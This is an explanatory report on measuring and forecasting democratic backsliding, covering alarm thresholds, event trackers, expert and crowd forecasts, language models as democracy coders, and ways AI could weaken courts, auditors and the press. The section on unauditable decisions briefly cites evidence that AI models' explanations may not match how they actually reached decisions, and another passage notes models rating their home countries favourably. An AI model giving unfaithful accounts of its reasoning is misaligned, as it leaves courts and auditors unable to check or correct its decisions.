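| Real declines starting each year | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
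|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.2 | 17.1 | 30% |
| 4.2 | 3.4 | 17.6 | 16% |
| 2.1 | 1.7 | 17.8 | 9% |

Catching more of the real cases would do little to make the alarms more reliable, because only nine declines happen a year. Raising the share caught from 80% to 100% would make 34% of the alarms true, while cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 5% would make 46% true.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on what people do when the alarm goes off. Suppose they can act now or wait a year, by which time they will know whether the alarm was true. Let $p$ be the probability that it is true, $B$ the benefit of acting in time, $C$ the cost of acting on a false alarm, and $h$ the chance that the window closes during the year. Acting now is worth $pB-(1-p)C$ on average, while waiting is worth $p(1-h)B$. Acting now is better when

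$$p>\frac{C}{C+hB}$$

A window of four to eight years suggests that $h$ is about 12% to 25%. If $h$ is 25% and $B$ is 20, their product is 5. Sending observers to trials might cause a loss of 1 if the alarm is false, which gives a threshold of $1/(1+5)$, or 17%. Freezing a country's grants might cause a loss of 10, because clinics and roads go unfunded, which gives a threshold of $10/(10+5)$, or 67%. An alarm that is right 30% of the time justifies sending observers now but not yet freezing grants.

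In the formula, the case for acting early also depends on whether the harm can be undone. If nothing irreversible can happen within the year, $h$ is zero and waiting is always better. If the government is about to replace the whole constitutional court, $h$ may be close to one, and the threshold for freezing grants falls from 67% to 33%. Making the response reversible lowers $C$, so a donor who holds money in an account for later release needs less certainty than one who cancels a project. But even frozen money can expire. Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 because it had not met the EU's conditions in time.

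These costs and benefits are invented, and in practice a year of waiting rarely settles whether an alarm was true. The less it settles, the less waiting is worth and the lower the thresholds are. The formula also leaves out the chance that a false alarm will lead people to ignore the next one.

### Why defenders of democracy disagree about when to sound the alarm

Somer and McCoy trace much of the disagreement to what they call regime uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether a government is carrying out policies its opponents dislike or changing the political system itself. Their main example is Turkey's referendum of September 2010, in which the government put 26 constitutional amendments to voters as a single package. Most strengthened civil liberties or social rights, but a few made it easier to pack the judiciary.

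Some democrats, whom Somer and McCoy call cautioners, judged each amendment separately, concluded that the good ones outweighed the bad, and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Alarmists saw the amendments on judges as part of a longer pattern and thought the damage could be irreversible. Strategic alarmists shared this fear but voted yes because they expected open opposition to make the government more authoritarian and alienate the government's supporters.

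Better data could narrow the gap between cautioners and alarmists, since they disagree partly about $p$. A record of how often similar changes to judicial appointments had led to captured courts would have helped Turkish voters in 2010. It would have helped the strategic alarmists less, because they already believed the threat was real. They disagreed with the other alarmists about which response would work, which can't be determined from a score for judicial independence.

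A warning can also weaken the response to it. Venezuela's opposition denounced the 2004 recall referendum against Hugo Chávez as fraudulent and then struggled to get its voters to the polls for local elections later that year. It boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, and Chávez's party took complete control of the legislature and later the Supreme Court. Turkish opposition politicians have instead learned to tell voters that elections are winnable, while admitting in private how unfair the contest has become. Somer and McCoy think this may have slowed Turkey's decline, though it hasn't stopped it.

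A government's opponents gain if it falls, so voters have reason to discount their warnings. An index published by people who aren't running for office should be more credible, but that may not be enough to prompt action. Bright Line Watch published its experts' 12-point downgrade in February 2025, but a month later the Democratic leader in the Senate helped Republicans avoid a government shutdown, angering many in his party. The Democrats united behind the threat of a shutdown in January 2026, after immigration officers killed two American citizens in Minneapolis. Somer and McCoy attribute the change to a growing sense of threat and the shock of the killings, not to a new index score.

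Agreeing on a shared reading of the threat may matter more than finding the right one. This is a good argument for a public index that people across parties accept, even if it is imprecise, because it gives them a common signal to act on. But a shared misreading can do great harm when the response is drastic. In 2002 and 2003, Venezuela's opposition tried to remove Chávez through a coup, a general strike and mass protests, and then spent years trying to recover its democratic legitimacy. The V-Dem Institute likewise warns in its brief that attempts to remove such leaders by irregular means are the most likely to end in breakdown. Defenders of democracy who disagree about the threat can still agree on measures that would do little harm if the warning proved false, such as a court challenge or a broad electoral coalition.

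## Monthly trackers, forecasts and machine coding

When a democracy declines within four years, waiting for an annual score can take up much of the time left to respond. Several groups have therefore built faster tools. Some record events within weeks, and others estimate the probability of future events. Nearly all depend on the news, which is a problem in countries where the government controls it.

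### A monthly log of events

Since August 2022, International IDEA has kept a monthly log of events that strengthen or weaken democracy in 173 countries. Its *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes the procedure. Analysts search a commercial archive of more than 120,000 media outlets and a free database that scans online news every 15 minutes. They link each event they select to one or more of 29 aspects of democracy, such as judicial independence, and grade its effect on a five-point scale from exceptionally negative to exceptionally positive. Each month's reports come out by the middle of the next month, roughly two to seven weeks after the events they cover.

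On 1 April 2025, Georgia's parliament passed several laws restricting the media and civil society, which the tracker rates as exceptionally negative. On its normal schedule, the tracker would have given readers this information by mid-May, ten months before V-Dem released its first scores for 2025.

An event qualifies if it has changed the situation so much that one of the country's annual scores will very likely move. Analysts also report events that haven't had this effect yet but very likely will within 12 months, and mark them "to watch". On 9 December 2025 Slovakia passed a law to abolish its whistleblower protection office, and eight days later the Constitutional Court suspended the law. The tracker marked the case "to watch". Slovakia's annual scores for 2025 might not reflect it, because the office stayed open. Each "to watch" entry is a forecast with a deadline, so anyone could test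 the tracker by counting how many led to such a change within 12 months.

The tracker is weaker on harms that don't begin with an event. When journalists reveal a long-standing problem, analysts add it to the country's background profile rather than reporting it as a new event. Under that rule, a 2017 newspaper story about the Australian tribunal's rulings on Robodebt might never have entered the log, even though publicity was the step in correcting the scheme that had failed.

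International IDEA warns that the grades aren't comparable between countries or over time, so a user can't add them up into a score. A country's overall grade for a month is normally the average of its events' grades, so a month with both a law that weakens the courts and a gender-balanced cabinet could be graded neutral, unless an analyst overrides the result. Analysts also add some events months late and file them under the month they happened, so the tracker looks somewhat faster in today's archive than it was.

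### Forecasting a change of category

V-Dem's *V-Forecast* estimates the risk that a country will drop to a lower regime category within two years, for example from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy. V-Dem calls such a drop an adverse regime transition. Three machine-learning models each estimate the risk from more than 400 variables, including V-Dem's own scores, income, coups, armed conflict and ethnic groups' access to power. The published figure is the average of their estimates.

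To test the method, V-Dem first trained the models on data up to 2009 and used the data for 2010 to forecast 2011 and 2012. It then added a year of data and repeated the exercise. Only about 4% of countries drop a category in a typical two-year window, so a forecaster who always said "no" would be right 96% of the time and completely useless. V-Dem therefore used two measures of how well the models rank countries by risk:

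- The area under the ROC curve was 0.85. If one picks at random a country that later dropped and one that didn't, the first had the higher estimated risk 85% of the time. Guessing gives 50%.
- The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.45. Roughly speaking, someone goes down the list from the riskiest country and stops at each one that really dropped. On average, 45% of the countries passed by then had dropped. Guessing gives about 4%.

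This is a good ranking of rare events, but more than half of the countries near the top would still be false alarms. The test probably overstates the models' accuracy a little. V-Dem says it used version 12 of its data throughout, so a simulated forecast for 2011 could draw on scores that coders revised after 2011.

The forecasts also depend on V-Dem's annual releases for most of their inputs, so an attack on the courts in February can't raise the estimated risk until the next dataset comes out. Because the target is a category, the models partly predict which countries are just above a category boundary.

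V-Dem seems to have stopped updating the forecasts. The latest ones cover 2022–2023, and four newer versions of the dataset have come out. *V-Forecast* also offers a companion tool, the Democratic Space Barometer, which predicts openings and closings in six areas, including elections and information. Its latest forecasts cover 2020–2021.

### Reading the headlines

A nowcast estimates the present situation from quickly available data, before the annual figure exists. In *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text*, Mayoral, Mueller and colleagues (2026) built one from newspaper headlines covering more than 170 countries. They used it to look for coups, irregular extensions of term limits and the weakening of the judiciary.

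The older way to find such events is to search for keywords, but journalists describe an attack on a court in many different words. Mayoral and colleagues instead use a language model to turn each headline into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then compare it with the embeddings of example headlines for each type of event. If $h$ is the embedding of a new headline, $e$ that of an example, and both have length 1, their similarity is

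$$s=\sum_j h_j e_j$$

A similarity score near 1 means that two headlines have nearly the same meaning. Vassallo (2026), in *Forecasting and Nowcasting with Text as Data*, gives the example of a headline about soldiers detaining a president, which scores as very similar to a headline about the military seizing power, although the two share no words. The system combines the scores for each country and month and suggests months in which an event probably happened, which a person then checks. This check makes it practical to use a sensitive detector, because a false alarm takes only a little time to read, whereas nobody checks an event that the detector missed.

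*Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, reports that the nowcast, trained on data from 1989 to 2014, beat keyword methods on later data up to October 2025. Vassallo, one of the nowcast's developers, says it works for coups and gives good results for term limits, but that human coding will remain important.

That order makes sense, because a coup produces a burst of unmistakable headlines around the world. A headline about Hungary's forced retirement of judges could have read "Parliament lowers retirement age", which probably resembles news about pensions more than news about other attacks on courts.

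The same team also forecasts the risk of each event over the next 12 months, and Vassallo reports the accuracy of these forecasts by type. The forecasts run from January 2010 to March 2025, and each uses only earlier data.

| Event | Area under ROC curve, all cases | Area under ROC curve, hard cases | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Term-limit evasion | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
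| Weakening of the judiciary | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

The "hard" cases are presumably countries with no recent event of that type. For the judiciary, accuracy drops to 0.68 in these cases, so the model ranks a safe case above a dangerous one in about a third of comparisons. An early warning would be most useful in these cases, because the risk is already obvious in a country that attacked its courts last year.

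Average precision, which corresponds to V-Dem's second measure, is highest for the judiciary, but perhaps only because attacks on courts are more common than coups. When the team forecast coups and term-limit evasion together, average precision was 0.14. Adding judicial events to the target raised it to 0.29, while the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.77 to 0.76. The ranking hadn't improved, so the increase in average precision came from having more events to predict.

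### Experts who expect the worst

Experts on a country can also make forecasts without a trained model. For years, Bright Line Watch has asked its political scientists how likely various events harmful to democracy are. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Andrew Little worked with Bright Line Watch to compare these forecasts with what happened, using 69 events that had clearly either occurred or not. Little also questioned whether expert ratings exaggerate democratic decline.

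The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, and 22% of them happened. When an expert gave an event a 40% to 50% chance, it happened less than a quarter of the time, and when an expert gave it more than 90%, it happened 61% of the time. The gap was widest in October 2024, when the average forecast was 44% and 11% of the events happened. Bad luck may explain part of that gap, because several questions concerned violence or disputes around the presidential election, and the winner was the candidate whose supporters had disputed the previous election.

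Little scores accuracy by squared error. If an expert says 70% and the event happens, the error is $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$, and if it doesn't, the error is $0.7^2=0.49$. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| | As given | Adjusted for pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The raw forecasts look worse against a stricter benchmark. Someone who answered 22% every time, the rate at which such events happen, would have scored $0.22\times0.78\approx0.17$. Individual experts did worse than this, and their median only equalled it. Nobody knew the 22% in advance, but the comparison suggests that knowledge of American politics did little to improve the forecasts until somebody processed the answers.

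Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. For $n$ experts with forecasts $p_i$ and average $\bar p$, and an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(p_i-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the typical expert's error, and the first term on the right is the error of the average forecast. The last term measures how much the experts disagree, and averaging their forecasts removes this part of the error. If three experts say 20%, 40% and 60% about an event that doesn't happen, their errors average 0.187, while the average forecast of 40% has an error of 0.16. Little used the median, for which the formula holds only approximately, but the same reasoning applies.

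Averaging can't remove an error that all the experts share. Forecasts that run 23 points too high add about $0.23^2\approx0.05$ to the squared error, however many experts take part. To correct for this, Little fitted a curve that converts each median forecast into the frequency with which such events happened. Of the 40 events with a median below 50%, only one occurred, the indictment of Hunter Biden. Of the 16 above 75%, 13 did. If 22% of all 69 events happened, only about one of the 13 in between did. Events that these experts put at around 60% have therefore usually not happened, while those they put at around 80% usually have.

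The final figure of 0.10 probably overstates the accuracy of the adjusted forecasts. Little doesn't describe a test on events left out of the fitting, and a flexible curve drawn through 69 points will partly fit random variation. The events also aren't independent, because many of them depend on the same few elections. The adjusted forecasts for Trump's second term are a better test. The curve lowered the estimated chance that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian by June 2025 from 50% to 14%, and she kept her job.

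The pessimism also matters for interpreting the ratings of American democracy. Experts gave the country an average of 65 out of 100 across the surveys, but those whose forecasts were neither too pessimistic nor too optimistic gave it 70. The experts who gave the lowest ratings made forecasts that were only slightly better than chance. This is a reason to give the optimistic half of the panel a little more weight, but it doesn't show that the low ratings were wrong, since an expert can misjudge next year and still describe this year correctly.

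### The Democracy Threat Index

In December 2025 Bright Line Watch brought its questions to Metaculus, a website where people compete to forecast events without betting money. Their U.S. Democracy Threat Index has 39 questions, each about whether a specific event will happen within a two-year period (Metaculus, 2025). One question on Bright Line Watch's list is whether the president or another official will direct federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order. The index is the average of the 39 probabilities, so a value of 40% means that forecasters expect about 16 of the events to happen. A $10,000 prize pool rewards accurate forecasts.

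Anyone can see every question and forecast, which is an advantage over an index that experts fill in privately. But the average gives all the questions equal weight, so three competitive races without a candidates' debate count as much as the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention.

The index for a period already under way also falls as time passes without the forecast events happening, even if the monthly risk stays the same. If an event has a 40% chance of happening over two years at constant risk, and it doesn't happen in the first year, its chance of happening in the second is $1-\sqrt{0.6}\approx23\%$. Bright Line Watch corrects for this when interpreting the trend. The effect doesn't apply to the index for 2027–2028, because that period hasn't started.

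Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a friendly but critical review on a blog popular among forecasters, objects mainly to the choice of questions. For example, a question about favours for firms counts payments to cryptocurrencies linked to the president. So far, only Republicans have engaged in this form of corruption, and a question writer who searched as hard for Democratic forms might have produced a different index. The review has no evidence of bad faith but argues that an outsider can't rule it out, which is a problem for an index meant to persuade people who distrust experts.

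The same problem distorts the index's values for past years. Metaculus filled in the values for 2021 to 2024 by checking which of the 39 events had happened then. But people writing questions in 2025 tend to think of current threats, so earlier years will look calmer even if they weren't. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 don't have this problem. They fell from 47% in late 2025 to 39% by the time of the review.

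Astral Codex Ten also raises the possibility of a coordinated attack on the forecasts. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and medians resist small attacks. If a question has 86 honest forecasters, most of them near 3.5%, and 20 partisans join and all say 99%, a plain average jumps to about 22%, while the median barely moves. If 100 partisans join, the median becomes 99%. The extra weight for recent forecasts lowers the number of partisans an attack needs. Astral Codex Ten would prefer a market with real money, where others profit by betting against the attackers.

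By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events still in the index for 2025–2026 had happened, according to Bright Line Watch. Four had happened before the launch. The other seven were the five that forecasters had considered most likely, which is a good sign, and two to which they had given chances of only 13% and 7%. The forecasts can't be scored fairly until the period ends on 31 December, because a question can resolve as "yes" at any time but normally as "no" only at the end, which makes the probabilities look too low in the meantime.

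The two surprises were failures to notice events more than failures to predict them. One question asked whether a senior military leader would enter politics within six months of active duty. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, met the definition when she filed as a candidate for Congress on 20 January 2026. Nobody resolved the question for about half a year, and Metaculus forecasters still put the probability at 7% when somebody did. The other event, a large government contract for a company that had donated to a group linked to the president, had also gone unnoticed. The index updates every day but had a detection lag of months, because somebody has to notice an event and match it to a definition.

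Bright Line Watch compares the human crowd with three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, which have all placed in the top ten of Metaculus tournaments with hundreds of entrants. Preseen and FutureSearch correctly put the Lacore question at 100% and 99%, citing her candidacy, and FutureSearch correctly put the contract question at 92%. Mantic missed both. The AI forecasters were also overconfident. Preseen gave 98% to the repeal of a state law against abusive lawsuits, where the crowd gave 3%, and Bright Line Watch found too little evidence to resolve the question.

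The correlation between the crowd and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 for 2025–2026, but 0.88 for 2027–2028, where nothing can have happened yet. Humans and machines mostly agree about the future but disagree about whether a past event meets a definition, which V-Dem's coders also have to judge every year. Definitions have caused other problems for Metaculus, which annulled a question about mergers because the question misdescribed how the government reviews them, and wrongly resolved one about military deployments before withdrawing it.

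Bright Line Watch also asked what would happen after an attempt. If the Justice Department opened a case against a leading opponent in 2027–2028, experts saw a 79% chance of charges but only a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. If an official ordered law enforcement to ignore a court order, they saw a 43% chance that the order would still be unenforced when the next president takes office. The chance of lasting damage is the product of two numbers:

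$$P(\text{damage})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

The second factor is closer to correction capacity than what most annual indicators measure. These questions measure it separately from the first factor. South Korea's scores after the martial law attempt did not separate the two. But the conditional answers have no track record yet, and the experts' usual pessimism probably inflates them.

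### Language models as coders

AI systems that can find a forgotten candidacy might also be able to answer V-Dem's questions every month, at almost no cost. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 the exact wording of 54 V-Dem questions for 171 countries, covering the year 2023. The models were given no documents and had to answer from their training. V-Dem published its 2023 scores after that training had ended, so the models couldn't simply repeat them.

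On average, GPT-4o's answers correlated with the experts' scores at 0.64 and Llama's at 0.50. On scales that often run from 0 to 4, GPT-4o rated countries an average of 0.28 points lower than the experts did, while Llama rated them 0.50 points higher. GPT-4o's ratings were lower than the experts' for about 80% of countries, and Llama's were higher for 97%. Both models matched the experts well on countries like Denmark, where V-Dem's experts agree with one another, and worst on countries like Libya and Rwanda, where they don't. So the models were least useful for the countries where V-Dem most needs help, although the experts may be the ones who are wrong there.

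The average of the two models came within about 0.1 points of the experts. This was mostly luck rather than the wisdom of crowds, because the models' errors happened to be in opposite directions and half of $0.50-0.28$ is 0.11. Two pessimistic models would have produced a pessimistic average. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models that answer questions on United Nations votes, where replacing one model with another changed measured support by almost 60 percentage points.

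V-Dem's measurement model already corrects for coders who score too generously, so it could treat a language model as one more coder and correct a constant bias. A bias that grows in countries that are difficult to code, as this one does, would be harder to correct.

Changing models would be even worse. If an index had used Llama one year and GPT-4o the next, the average score would have dropped by 0.78 points with no change in any country. Companies retire old models, so an index would face this problem every year or two. The new model could rate past years again, but the training data of a model trained in 2026 would include what happened in Poland after 2015, so its rating of Poland in 2014 would suffer from the same hindsight as a human coder's.

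Newer models have done little or no better than GPT-4o. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe 2026) repeated the exercise with 53 of the questions, on which GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.63. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, also reached 0.63, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.59. JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of text, reached 0.68. The newer models had an advantage, because V-Dem's scores for 2023 were public before their training and they may have memorized some of them. But these are cheap or small models answering from memory, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest current systems could do with a week's worth of laws, court rulings and newspapers to read.

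Every model did worse on scores that had changed since the year before, which is the most important result for early warning. Correlation across countries hardly tests for this, because most scores stay the same from one year to the next. Reusing V-Dem's 2022 scores as the answers for 2023 would give an almost perfect correlation without detecting any changes. A useful test would measure accuracy only on the scores that changed, and count false alarms among those that didn't.

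*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) treats agreement between models as a sign of reliability but not of accuracy, because models that learned from overlapping texts can share a bias. It recommends using models for a cheap first pass over many countries and having experts concentrate on the cases where the models disagree. That seems right for now, although the experts would miss any bias that all the models share.

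### When the press is captured

All of these instruments except V-Dem's forecasts depend heavily on what journalists publish. Suppose a government attacks its courts ten times a year and a free press reports 90% of the attacks, so a monitoring system counts nine. The government then takes over most of the newspapers and doubles its attacks to twenty, but the press reports only 30% of them. The system now counts six, a third fewer than before, so the country appears to have improved.

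A careful reader would treat silence differently in the two situations. Say that, before looking at the news, there is an even chance that the government attacked the courts this month. If the press reports 90% of attacks and is silent, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5}\approx9\%$$

If the press reports only 30% of such events, the absence of a report lowers the chance that one happened only to about 41%. A model could allow for this if it learned from another source that the press is captured. A system trained on headlines up to 2014 has learned how news related to events in those years. If a country's press has lost its freedom since then, the system will overestimate how strongly a lack of reports shows that nothing happened.

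International IDEA's tracker, which human analysts compile, has a similar weakness. The analysts normally require several independent sources, or one of international standing. This rule keeps out rumours, but it becomes harder to satisfy when independent outlets close, as many did in Nicaragua. It helps that the analysts can also read court judgments and consult local experts, as long as the experts dare to answer.

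Censorship may also affect a model through its training text. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) cites earlier research by Zhou and Zhang, which found that models describe China more favourably when prompted in Chinese than in English. Propaganda in the training text doesn't fully explain the study's own results, though. Six models rated press freedom in 180 countries, generally lower than experts did. Five of the six rated their home countries relatively more favourably, a bias that would matter if an American model rated American courts.

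A model that reads the press can therefore rate such a country to some extent, but how well depends on the type of damage. Foreign newspapers will report a coup whatever the local ones do, and they may well report the capture of a constitutional court, but they will rarely notice that an audit office has lost a third of its staff. Autocratic legalism is easier to spot in one respect, because governments usually have to publish their laws. A system that read official gazettes could find a new rule on judges' retirement on the day it appeared, even if no newspaper mentioned it, but it would still miss private pressure such as a minister's phone call to an editor.

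## How AI could weaken oversight, and which existing scores would move

The governments of Hungary and Poland weakened their courts on purpose, and the people responsible were easy to identify. AI might also weaken oversight institutions without anyone intending it, for instance by overwhelming a court with plausible paperwork. Researchers have proposed at least six ways this could happen. They have measured the increase in machine-written text in some detail, but most of the other proposed mechanisms are still supported by argument rather than measurement.

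### Courts and complaint offices flooded with text

Writing a lawsuit, an objection or a request for records used to take effort and some expertise, which kept the number of submissions near what officials could read. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, describe this effort as an implicit filter. AI removes most of the effort of writing, but officials still have to read what arrives, and the law often requires them to answer it.

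A modest increase can do a lot of damage when an office is already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the office finishes them at an average rate $\mu$, and the average time from filing to decision is

$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

If an office can finish 100 cases a month and receives 90, each case takes a tenth of a month. If it receives 99, each case takes a month, so 10% more filings make the process ten times slower. Above 100, the backlog grows without limit.

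The best evidence comes from US federal courts. For two decades, people without a lawyer brought about 11% of civil cases in these courts, not counting prisoners' cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share had reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The increase was concentrated in cases where the main task is to put one's story into proper form, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and it was almost absent from patents and securities fraud. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of motions, responses and orders per court in the first 180 days of cases brought without a lawyer was 158% above the average from before capable AI. Courts can't add judgeships to handle the extra work, because only Congress can create them.

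*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) finds nearly the same rise but gives two reasons not to call it a deluge yet. Total filings grew by only 2.9%, because cases with lawyers became slightly rarer. And the complaints that looked machine-written didn't tie up the courts for long, since courts dismissed 61% of them, usually at an early stage, compared with 54% of the others. These complaints contained more legal citations than the others, but the people who filed them won no more often.

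Outside the courts, the evidence is broader but weaker. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 surges in demand for public services in 11 jurisdictions. It includes a surge only if officials or a reputable outside source attributed it to AI, and in 58 cases officials did. Some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain moderate so far, and their method can't prove that AI caused it.

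Attempts to stop a flood of AI-written submissions may do more harm than the flood itself. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing his own papers, after he had allegedly flooded a trial court with documents, many of them written with AI (Hill 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). That order affects one man, but the fees Australia has considered reintroducing for freedom-of-information requests would affect everybody. Japanese authorities have blocked some submissions to a public consultation based on their internet address. Schmitz and colleagues think such obstacles will usually stop a flood, but the obstacles also deter poor and inexperienced people the most. A fee could keep out someone like a Robodebt victim, while an organised campaign could pay it.

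### Skills that officials stop using

An auditor who lets AI draft every report gets less practice at finding errors, and recruits may never learn to find them. After some years, a person still approves each report but can no longer tell when the draft is wrong.

So far, researchers have observed AI use but hardly any loss of skill. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that more than 60% of US federal judges have used AI at least once. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey cited in *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026), 64% of federal employees said they used an AI application at least several times a week. Fabricated citations have turned up in the work of lawyers, prosecutors and even judges, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. This shows that some judges didn't check the citations, but not that they had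 lost the ability to.

The best-known measurement of lost skill is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may also have differed. Judges and auditors could lose skill in a similar way, but this is still a prediction.

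### Decisions nobody can audit

Robodebt's formula can be stated in one sentence, and a court could find the flaw once somebody brought a case. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect decisions made by AI models to be much harder to check, for three reasons. A model's explanation may not match how it reached the decision, and they cite experimental evidence of this. There may be too many decisions to review one by one. The company that built the model may also be able to withhold the records as trade secrets.

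The argument from numbers is weaker than it looks, because auditors can take a sample. A random sample of 400 decisions estimates the error rate to within about five percentage points, whether the system made ten thousand decisions or ten million:

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{400}}\approx0.05$$

Sampling works only if the auditor can get the files and decide each case afresh, a skill officials may be losing. It also doesn't help anyone whose case was wrongly decided but not sampled. Trade secrecy is easier to deal with, since a government can refuse to buy systems whose records its courts can't inspect.

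For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed civil servants in AI-related jobs and concluded that AI agents intensify problems public bodies already have, such as the need to monitor a system continuously. Most of the government tools in the dataset of 84 surges still handle a single step of a process. It is therefore mainly a prediction that AI will produce large numbers of important decisions that no court can reconstruct.

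### Officials who could have refused

A leader who gives an unlawful order needs people to carry it out, and they can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon, it credited parliament's quick vote against martial law partly to citizens' resistance and partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. If software did more of the work of government, fewer people could obstruct or expose an unlawful order.

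Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable than those that need their citizens' taxes, and a government that needs fewer soldiers and clerks because of AI might also become less accountable. An AI model can also refuse instructions, but its developer or whoever configures it decides which ones. The power to refuse would then move from thousands of officials to a few people.

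There seems to be no well-documented case yet of a government using AI to get around officials who had refused an order. President Trump did not need AI to fire the inspectors general in January 2025. This mechanism is still almost entirely a prediction, but it would be among the most dangerous because it affects enforcement against people in power, which is the last step of correction.

### A press with more to check and less money

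Faking a recording now costs very little, but finding out who made it can take investigators weeks. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice, generated by AI, urged them not to vote in the primary. Tracing the calls to their source took a multistate investigation. The predicted harm is that journalists will spend so much time tracing fakes that they have less time to find out what the government did.

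There is little evidence of large effects. George and Klaus report that AI influenced the many elections of 2024 less than people had feared. They also cite Romania, where a court annulled the first round of a presidential election after a Russian operation that reportedly used AI among other tools. AI's contribution is hard to separate from the rest of that operation.

Lost revenue could matter more. If a search engine answers a question, fewer readers visit the newspaper that did the reporting, its advertising income falls and it employs fewer reporters. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that American users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. People who see summaries may be asking different kinds of questions, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Newspapers were also losing money long before AI summaries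 appeared, and nobody has yet shown how much AI has reduced investigative reporting. If small regional papers have the least money to spare, the loss would hurt the kind of paper that improved famine relief in India.

### Regulators that depend on the firms they oversee

A regulator of AI companies may have to rely on their tests because it can't run its own. It may also use their models for its daily work, and then hesitate to punish a supplier it can't easily replace. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe three things a government can come to depend on: chips, cloud computing and access to the model itself. A government that depends on access to a model also gets the developer's rules about what the model will and won't do, and officials may not notice the influence of those rules.

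This kind of dependence has a precedent in banking, where regulators have let large banks calculate parts of their own risk with their own models since the 1990s. Regulators could reduce their dependence on AI suppliers by using models that anyone can download and run, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge, but they would still need hardware and people who can adapt the models. This mechanism is plausible, but the argument for it is based on how agencies depend on their AI suppliers, not on a documented case of an agency treating its supplier leniently.

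### Which items would register the damage

The table lists, for each mechanism, the existing items whose scores seem most likely to change. The dates apply if the damage happens in January 2027 and the raters notice it immediately, which they often won't.

| Mechanism | State of the evidence | Items most likely to fall | Earliest score | What would probably stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | Observed in courts and complaint offices; moderate strain | World Justice Project: delay in civil justice. Freedom House: government transparency, if new fees restrict requests | October 2027; early 2028 | V-Dem: independence of courts and compliance with them |
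| Lost skills | Wide use of AI observed; loss of skill predicted | V-Dem: executive oversight, legislative investigations | March 2028 | V-Dem: merit in state appointments |
| Decisions nobody can audit | Unreliable explanations observed; effect on appeals mostly predicted | World Justice Project: due process in administrative proceedings. Freedom House: due process | October 2027; early 2028 | V-Dem: impartial public administration |
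| Replacing officials who could refuse | Predicted | V-Dem: merit in state appointments, if loyalists run the systems | March 2028 | Nearly everything, until the government gives an unlawful order |
| Synthetic content and lost press revenue | Fakes and lost clicks observed; loss of reporting predicted | RSF: economic indicator. V-Dem: how critical the media are | May 2028; March 2028 | V-Dem: censorship and harassment of journalists |
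| Dependent regulators | Predicted | World Justice Project: improper influence on enforcement | October 2027 | V-Dem: courts, legislature and media |

The World Justice Project's household polls detect court delays better than deliberate attacks, because people know how long they have waited for a judgment, whatever caused the delay. But delay is one of seven items under civil justice, which is one of eight headings. If the delay score fell by 0.20, the country's total would fall by only $0.20/56$, or less than 0.004.

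Scores on V-Dem's public administration question might even rise as oversight weakens. Coders judge whether officials follow the law and treat like cases alike, as opposed to favouring friends or discriminating. Software that applies the same wrong rule to everybody treats like cases alike. Robodebt broke the law, so a coder who knew this should have given a lower score, but one looking mainly for favouritism would have found none.

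RSF's economic indicator best matches lost press revenue. In its 2025 edition, RSF reported that news organisations in 160 of 180 countries achieved financial stability only with difficulty or not at all. An index of government censorship would not have measured most of these financial difficulties.

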